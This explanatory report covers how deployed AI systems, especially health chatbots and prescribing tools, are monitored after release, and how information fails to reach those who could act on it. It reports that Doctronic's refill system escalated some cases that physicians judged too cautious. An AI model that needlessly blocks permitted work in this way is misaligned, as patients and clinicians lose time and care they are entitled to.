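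Rare faults are harder to detect when each clinic's records are kept apart. Suppose the supplier serves 40 clinics like this one, each with 100,000 conversations a year, and one conversation in 100,000 leads to a child getting a harmful dose. Each clinic will have one case a year on average. By chance, about 15 clinics will have none in a given year, 15 will have one and ten will have more than one. Most clinics would therefore have no reason to suspect more than a single mistake. If the clinics reported every case, the supplier would know of about 40 a year. Even if they reported only a quarter, it would have about ten similar cases, which would be hard to dismiss.

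The companies' roles don't always divide this way. OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and also provides the product, so it has the first two kinds of information for its consumer service. When Microsoft hosts a Mistral model, Microsoft receives the usage data. The language-learning app Duolingo Max uses an OpenAI model, so Duolingo and OpenAI both receive data from lessons, though customers often expect the host not to look at that data.

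Supervision in Europe is similarly divided. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, generally, products built on them by the model's developer or another company in its group. National authorities supervise most other providers and deployers. In the case of the father's conversation, the AI Office would therefore supervise the developer, while national authorities would supervise the supplier and the clinic. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to explain their systems and keep data, but these powers help only if someone has noticed a reason to use them.

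Other countries have the same problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that most provisions aimed at companies in the chain apply to providers or deployers, and often include no way to pass findings to someone who can act on them.

### Why the information doesn't travel

#### Contracts and data protection

Business customers expect their AI vendor to keep their data confidential. Stein and colleagues note that hosts may still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial reasons. How much hosts can learn depends on the contract. Suppose the supplier's contract requires the developer to delete every conversation as soon as it has sent the reply. This protects the father's privacy, but if the developer later discovers that the model confuses children's ages, it can't search old conversations for other victims.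 The developer could run a classifier before deletion and keep only the counts, but this would help only if the classifier had already been set up to detect the right problem.

Data protection law adds further limits. People type their illnesses, names and family troubles into chatbots, so Stein and colleagues recommend analysing usage data only with consent or with methods that protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues note that investigators need detailed logs to trace what led to an incident, but privacy is a reason to keep as little data as possible. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

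The Digital Omnibus allows providers and deployers to exceptionally process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must not give any other party access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Under this provision, the clinic could check whether the chatbot gives worse answers to one ethnic group, but it couldn't pool its patients' data with that of the supplier's 39 other clinics, even if it had too few patients of its own to detect a difference.

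#### Open-weight models and personal accounts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. If the supplier runs the model on rented cloud servers, the cloud company still processes the data. If the clinic runs the model on its own computer, the developer cannot see how it is used. The patients gain privacy, and the clinic has complete logs. But only the clinic can then look for problems, and collecting usage data from thousands of such small hosts would be very difficult.

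Personal accounts produce almost the reverse situation. Suppose a hospital doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot on her own phone and asks for a summary. The chatbot's provider has the text but may not know that a patient's treatment depends on it, and the hospital has no log. The exemption for personal use wouldn't apply, since she is doing her job. A ban may make staff less willing to admit what they use, so the hospital would probably learn more by offering an approved tool that is just as convenient and asking staff, without threats, what else they use.

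#### Cost and incentives

The provider pays for monitoring, while much of the benefit goes to patients, other companies and the public. The findings can also be unwelcome to the provider. Learning of a serious incident may start a legal deadline for reporting it, and a written record of a known fault may be used in a lawsuit. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. Independent organisations avoid some of this conflict of interest, but they need money and access to data.

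Studying how people use their products helps companies improve and sell them. This explains why OpenAI and Anthropic collect so much usage data, and perhaps why they publish some of it. They have less reason to publish details that might help a competitor. Rivals could use figures by industry to see where demand is growing, and figures by region to see which markets a company has neglected.

### What developers say they do

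Sidhu and colleagues (2026) examined the published safety and security policies of 11 AI developers. The table shows how many of the 11 clearly describe each practice.

| Practice | Clearly described | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| User monitoring | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Reporting channels | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Output monitoring | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistle-blowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
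| Downstream attribution (tracing outputs or use after they leave the developer) | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The last row is the most relevant to the clinic. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly describe something of this kind. Microsoft sells its customers a tool for monitoring the applications they build, while NVIDIA describes watermarks, hidden patterns that let software recognise text or images made by its models. A watermark could show that a leaflet came from an NVIDIA model, but not that a parent had relied on it.

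"User monitoring" is also narrower than it sounds. According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary, the policies of OpenAI and xAI mainly concern catching people who misuse the models. A system built for that purpose is not designed to flag a worried father. Cohere's policy mentions unexpected patterns of use after release, which is closer to what the clinic needs.

These counts cover what companies publish in one kind of document, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that they don't reflect the full scope of internal practice. Anthropic, for example, is counted as not mentioning user monitoring, although it built Clio to study how people use Claude. The table is therefore better evidence of companies' public commitments than of what they do. Those commitments still matter, because if a company never promised to do something, it can stop without telling the public.

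Developers' promises to share information can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% for its commitment to share information with other companies and governments, because the commitment relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has seven indicators on monitoring after release, which cover matters such as bug bounties, legal protection for outside testers, incident reporting, contact with governments and feedback. A developer could do well on all seven without saying what people use its models for. Even so, *Silent Updates* reports that the index found disclosure after release to be one of the weakest areas across developers.

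### Proposals for closing the gap

Stein and colleagues want governments to request specific figures from AI companies, and they give a drawback for many of these figures. The table shows four of the figures.

| Figure | What it could reveal | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total traffic | Which products are growing fast enough to need study | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Heavy reliance on one model in a critical sector | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
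| Use by region | Whether economic effects follow adoption | Also commercially sensitive |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Which uses regulators should examine first | Also commercially sensitive |

None of these requires anyone to share a conversation, which removes much of the privacy objection. Very small counts would still need protection, because a report of "one question about an infant" from a village clinic may identify the family.

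The objection about trade secrets is stronger. Governments could keep each company's figures confidential and publish only totals, as statistical offices commonly do. But Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the figures from competitors but let the authority publish or act on them when people are at risk.

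Governments can ask companies for such data or require them to provide it. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer its surveys. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up and easier to change, but most of the data may come from companies on good terms with the government, and a company with something to hide can decline. A compulsory scheme avoids this if officials know what to ask for, but otherwise companies will spend money on producing figures that nobody uses.

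A law could limit the burden by exempting small companies. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, apply only to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. But size is a poor measure of risk here. A chatbot that answers medical questions for 40 clinics has far fewer users than a photo-editing app, though its mistakes are more serious. A threshold based on both the number of users and the kind of use would work better, but the authority would first need some usage data to apply it.

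Other proposals would create new sources of information. Governments could fund outside researchers and give them access to data that companies don't publish, or appoint an ombudsman to whom people could report harm from AI. Stein and colleagues also support identifiers for AI agents, which would show a website or company that it is dealing with an agent and who is responsible for it. An identifier could shorten an investigation like the one into the Medicare breach if the agent displayed it, but it wouldn't help with harms that involve no agent, like the father's.

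A comment quoted in *Information Flow*, published by NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, sensibly suggests that developers are best placed to document what a model can and can't do. Deployers, if they get that information, are best placed to assess a specific use. European rules already require model developers to give some information to companies that build on their models. Under the Code of Practice, a developer should normally answer such a company's request within 14 days if the company needs the information to understand the model or comply with the law. The Code's main provision for getting information from others to developers is that developers should make it easier to report serious incidents.

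The clinic and its supplier could agree by contract to report to each other, without a new law. Each month the clinic would send the number of questions about medicines and about infants, the errors its nurse found and the share of replies nobody checked. The supplier would give notice before changing the model and tell every clinic about faults found at any of them. The other 39 clinics could then block questions about infants the morning after the first child received the wrong dose. Patients' words would need to leave the clinic only if someone had to investigate a particular reply.

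## What has monitoring looked like in health care?

Health regulators have run surveillance programmes since the 1960s, but the legal duties apply to medicines and medical devices, and much of the generative AI in hospitals is neither. The generative tools include chatbots, assistants that summarise patients' records, and scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Most of the AI that the FDA has authorised reads images such as X-rays and scans. Evidence about these image-reading devices is little help in judging generative tools, because a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan has far fewer uses and ways to fail.

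Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirms that voice tools fall outside medical device regulation if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Such a tool could do serious harm by leaving an allergy out of a note, but device law wouldn't require its maker to look for such omissions. The MHRA advises users to consider for themselves what safe deployment requires, which leaves much of the work to hospitals.

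### How much anyone knows about harm

There is little evidence even on whether authorised devices help. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from a set starting point. Twelve had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies (62%) were observational, with small groups of similar patients, and they often excluded vulnerable people.

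The other 1,354 devices may still help patients. Many companies get authorisation by showing that a device resembles one already on sale, which may not require a trial. Lunde counted trials and publications, so a hospital that tracks its device carefully but publishes nothing would not appear. But if nobody has measured how a device affects patients, a monitoring team has no baseline and can't easily tell a bad month from a normal one.

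A survey by ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, is more relevant to generative tools. Most of its 124 respondents lead quality, safety, risk or compliance work. Scribes were the AI tools respondents encountered most often (37%), followed by decision support built into patient records (31%) and chatbots or other language-model assistants (31%).

| In the past year, had the respondent met an AI output that seemed wrong or misleading? | Share | Approximate number of people |
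|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 38 |
| No | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 43 |

Nine per cent of respondents, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. None of these figures is an error rate, because one respondent may have heard of a single bad note among 50,000 and another of a dozen among 500. The published results also combine all kinds of tool, so they don't show how many of the errors came from scribes. The figures are probably too low, because people in these jobs mostly hear about errors that someone else noticed and reported.

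The most useful result may be that 35% were unsure. If a hospital's head of patient safety doesn't know whether its AI produced a wrong output in the past year, the hospital probably has no reliable way to find out.

ECRI has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972, and it now explicitly accepts reports of AI errors. Staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. The channel takes near misses as well as harms, and it isn't limited to products that the law counts as devices, so a nurse could report an AI scribe that invented a symptom. But like other passive surveillance, it can't show how common such errors are.

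### What regulators are building

The FDA has also hired ECRI to help with active monitoring. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. A few weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said the work would involve developing a framework with American hospitals, and ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Hospitals can count how often they use a device, so the project could eventually supply the usage data that the reporting channel lacks. But it concerns medical devices, and an AI scribe or general chatbot may not be classed as one.

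Schabacker also doubts that a nominal human check protects patients much. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI system has read, but if the clinician only glances at it, the hospital still doesn't know how often serious mistakes are caught. He wants hospitals to audit the human check and decide in advance who may take a tool out of service. The same advice would suit a hospital whose doctors sign AI-written notes at the end of a long shift.

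American guidance on generative AI devices is at an earlier stage. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and writing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

Britain has a more detailed proposal, from an independent National Commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025 and that published its recommendations a year later. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation if it performed safely with real patients. Monitoring would then continue for as long as the model was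 in use. The public could look up a device's safety information, including any adverse incidents.

Queiroz (2026), in *Reino Unido quer vigiar IA na saúde*, describes how this might work for manufacturers. They could have to include a monitoring plan in their application and send the regulator periodic performance reports. In return, the regulator would let them make certain changes, within limits it had agreed beforehand, without restarting the approval process. A company that builds a medical product on a general-purpose model should disclose which model it uses, what risks that creates and what it will do if the service stops. Hospitals would then know whose updates to watch for, although the disclosure wouldn't oblige the model's developer to announce them.

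The Commission also wants contracts to state what the manufacturer and the hospital must each do, so that front-line staff don't carry most of the burden once a product is in use. It recommends updating the definition of a medical device and reviewing Class I, the lowest risk class, in which many manufacturers place their own software. Depending on where the new boundaries fall, surveillance duties could extend to some scribes that they don't cover now.

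These ideas have support among people who chose to respond to the Commission's call for evidence. Of the 761 respondents, 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). But the ideas remain recommendations, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) states that the government will respond separately. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the staff and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, makes a similar point about money and enforcement, and warns that a decline in a model's performance at a particular hospital can go unnoticed for months.

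### From a finding to a change: Nairobi and Utah

Penda Health redesigned its tool in Nairobi after learning that clinicians often didn't ask it for advice. A team that measured only the quality of the answers might instead have improved advice that many clinicians never saw.

Utah offers a second case, which involves a regulator and has more published data. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, so that the state can study a service the rule would otherwise block. In one such pilot, the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, from a list that began with 191 drugs. Drug Topics (2026) describes Utah's refill pilots as using generative AI. In the first phase, a physician checks every refill the system recommends before it reaches a pharmacist.

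Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Number in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
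| It recommended renewal and only the second physician found that appropriate | 43 |
| It recommended renewal and neither physician found that appropriate | 22 |
| It escalated the case and the physician agreed | 193 |
| It escalated the case and the physician thought this too cautious | 87 |

The results show either 91% or 97% agreement, depending on how agreement is counted. The higher figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. This standard is lenient because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, not those the first had approved. Some of the 22 remaining cases may have needed only a blood pressure reading or another piece of information. In phase one, a physician catches these cases before a pharmacist sees them, but in phase two the system may send refills directly to the pharmacist.

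The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also relied on the information the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the system had not asked a patient about fainting, a reviewer might have agreed with a refill that a doctor who had examined the patient would have refused. Checking for such omissions would require interviewing some of the patients separately.

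The 87 over-cautious escalations raise a conflict over how the monitoring data should be used. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more refills. That would save patients and physicians time, but unless the system also got better at telling cases apart, it would approve more refills it should have stopped. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and describes agreements written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. A company that hopes to sell a fast and cheap service may still want fewer escalations.

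#### Changes to the refill pilot

Utah has since tightened the test for leaving phase one. Originally the whole pilot could advance after 250 filled prescriptions. Now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, and the state still has to approve the move. If the list had ten groups of equal size, a typical group might have had only 25 prescriptions under the old rule. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 12% after 25 prescriptions without an error, compared with 1.2% after 250. The old rule could also have let a less common group advance because of refills for blood pressure tablets.

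The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can sometimes cause dangerous ones. The Office's published account doesn't link either change to a particular finding. Monitoring may have prompted the changes, but so may doctors' criticism of the pilot.

That criticism began with the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" of safety and governance. The pilot does have limits and supervision, but the published results only compare the system with its reviewers. They don't compare its patients with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. The law firm Hooper Lundy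 reports that the incidents so far ranked between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. Those rankings are reassuring, but they cover only the incidents that reviewers caught. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, which also discusses proposals for new pilots.

### What can 100 or 500 patients rule out?

Utah's first AI pilot for new prescriptions began on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's system treats mild to moderate acne in adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs, and the system analyses the skin and recommends a cream or gel from a short list. Hard stops, such as being under 18, being pregnant or breastfeeding, or having severe acne, block a prescription or send the patient to a physician.

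The physicians' checks loosen over three stages. In the first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the system has issued them. In the third, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second roughly the next 500 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Utah's general description of such pilots is stricter, calling for "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can leave the first stage.

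The table applies the rule of three to these numbers. For comparison, it includes Utah's pilot with Legion Health, which refills psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce says that pilot has stages of 250 and 1,000 requests.

| Pilot and stage | Cases checked | Highest error rate that a clean record would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, before sending | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, after sending | 500 | 0.6% |
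| Legion, before sending | 250 | 1.2% |
| Legion, after sending | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Monitoring 100 patients is enough to detect a system that often picks the wrong cream, but it will probably miss rare, serious errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case, and a 55% chance that the first 600 include none.

Utah allows a pilot to advance with 95% agreement between the system and the physicians. Five disagreements in 100 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%, and a system with a true rate of 8% would pass a test of this size nearly one time in five. Legion has to exceed 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second, although it only continues treatments that a clinician has already chosen. Legion's stricter thresholds are defensible because errors with psychiatric medicines can do far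 more damage than errors with acne creams, and because physicians may reasonably prefer different creams for the same patient.

Utah also requires zero missed hard stops, but only patients who should be stopped test this rule. If ten of the first 100 applicants are pregnant or otherwise excluded, and the system stops all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla could learn more by adding artificial applicants who should trigger each rule, and Utah plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

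Having two reviewers helps if they notice different things. If each independently catches 80% of errors, together they miss 4%. But they won't be fully independent if both work from the same photographs and answers, and neither can spot a pregnancy that the patient hasn't mentioned.

Fadul points out that Nolla had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. If it made no errors in that many, the upper limit would be 0.03%, far below anything the live stages can establish. But that limit would apply only to patients like those in the test, who answer the questions in the same way and take similar photographs. The live pilot may attract people with other aims, such as getting tretinoin, a permitted drug that is also a popular treatment for wrinkles. They could upload old photographs of their acne. Reviewers might then judge every prescription correct even as a growing share of customers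 had no acne.

#### What happens after the first 600

By the third stage, reviewers may see only one prescription in ten. If a rare fault produces five harmful prescriptions in a year, a random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one. The pilot therefore relies increasingly on patients to report problems. Nolla's weekly progress check-ins help because they cover every patient, not only those who complain, but the patients with the worst reactions may cancel their subscriptions.

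Utah's plan for responding to problems is unusually clear. A company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. That report pauses autonomous prescribing and restores physician review of every case. Monthly and quarterly reports cover agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring, but lets it share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which gives it a financial reason to look for problems.

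Nolla's system may not be generative. The public descriptions concern image analysis and a treatment recommendation, and the recommendation could come from either a language model or a fixed table of rules. Utah also expects strict rule-based limits on what such systems may prescribe. The acne pilot is therefore better evidence about how to loosen supervision in stages than about how generative AI behaves. Doctronic's results are more relevant to generative systems, but they come from a narrow task with a fixed list of drugs. A hospital chatbot that answers any question would need far more cases, because a clean record on acne questions would be no evidence about its answers on chest pain.

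### Has monitoring reduced harm?

None of these programmes has shown that monitoring made patients safer. The Nairobi study compared clinicians who had an AI tool with clinicians who didn't, so it tested the tool rather than the monitoring. Utah's figures show how often physicians agreed with the software. Testing monitoring itself would require comparing harm to patients in the same service with and without monitoring.

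The potential benefits also remain unmeasured. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that not taking prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and he attributes part of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. If easier refills help, patients in the pilot should go fewer days without their medicine. Pharmacy records could show whether they do, but agreement rates don't measure this. Repeat use, which Pavelle calls "off the charts", shows that people find the service convenient.

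Clinicians who had Penda's redesigned tool made fewer treatment errors than those without it, which is indirect evidence that monitoring helps. But the redesign, Penda's encouragement of its staff and the quality of the model all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from monitoring.

In a fairer test, a hospital group would start monitoring its chatbot at a randomly chosen half of its clinics, and at the rest six months later. Meanwhile, an outside team would count harmful errors at all the clinics in the same way. If harmful errors occur in 0.2% of conversations and monitoring halves them, the team would have to read about 23,500 conversations from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three minutes each, reading them all would take about 2,350 hours. The team would need even more conversations because those at the same clinic tend to resemble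 one another.

The team would also be ethically obliged to warn the patient, and probably the clinic, if it found a dangerous reply at a clinic without monitoring. Those clinics would then get some of the benefit of monitoring, which would shrink the measured difference.
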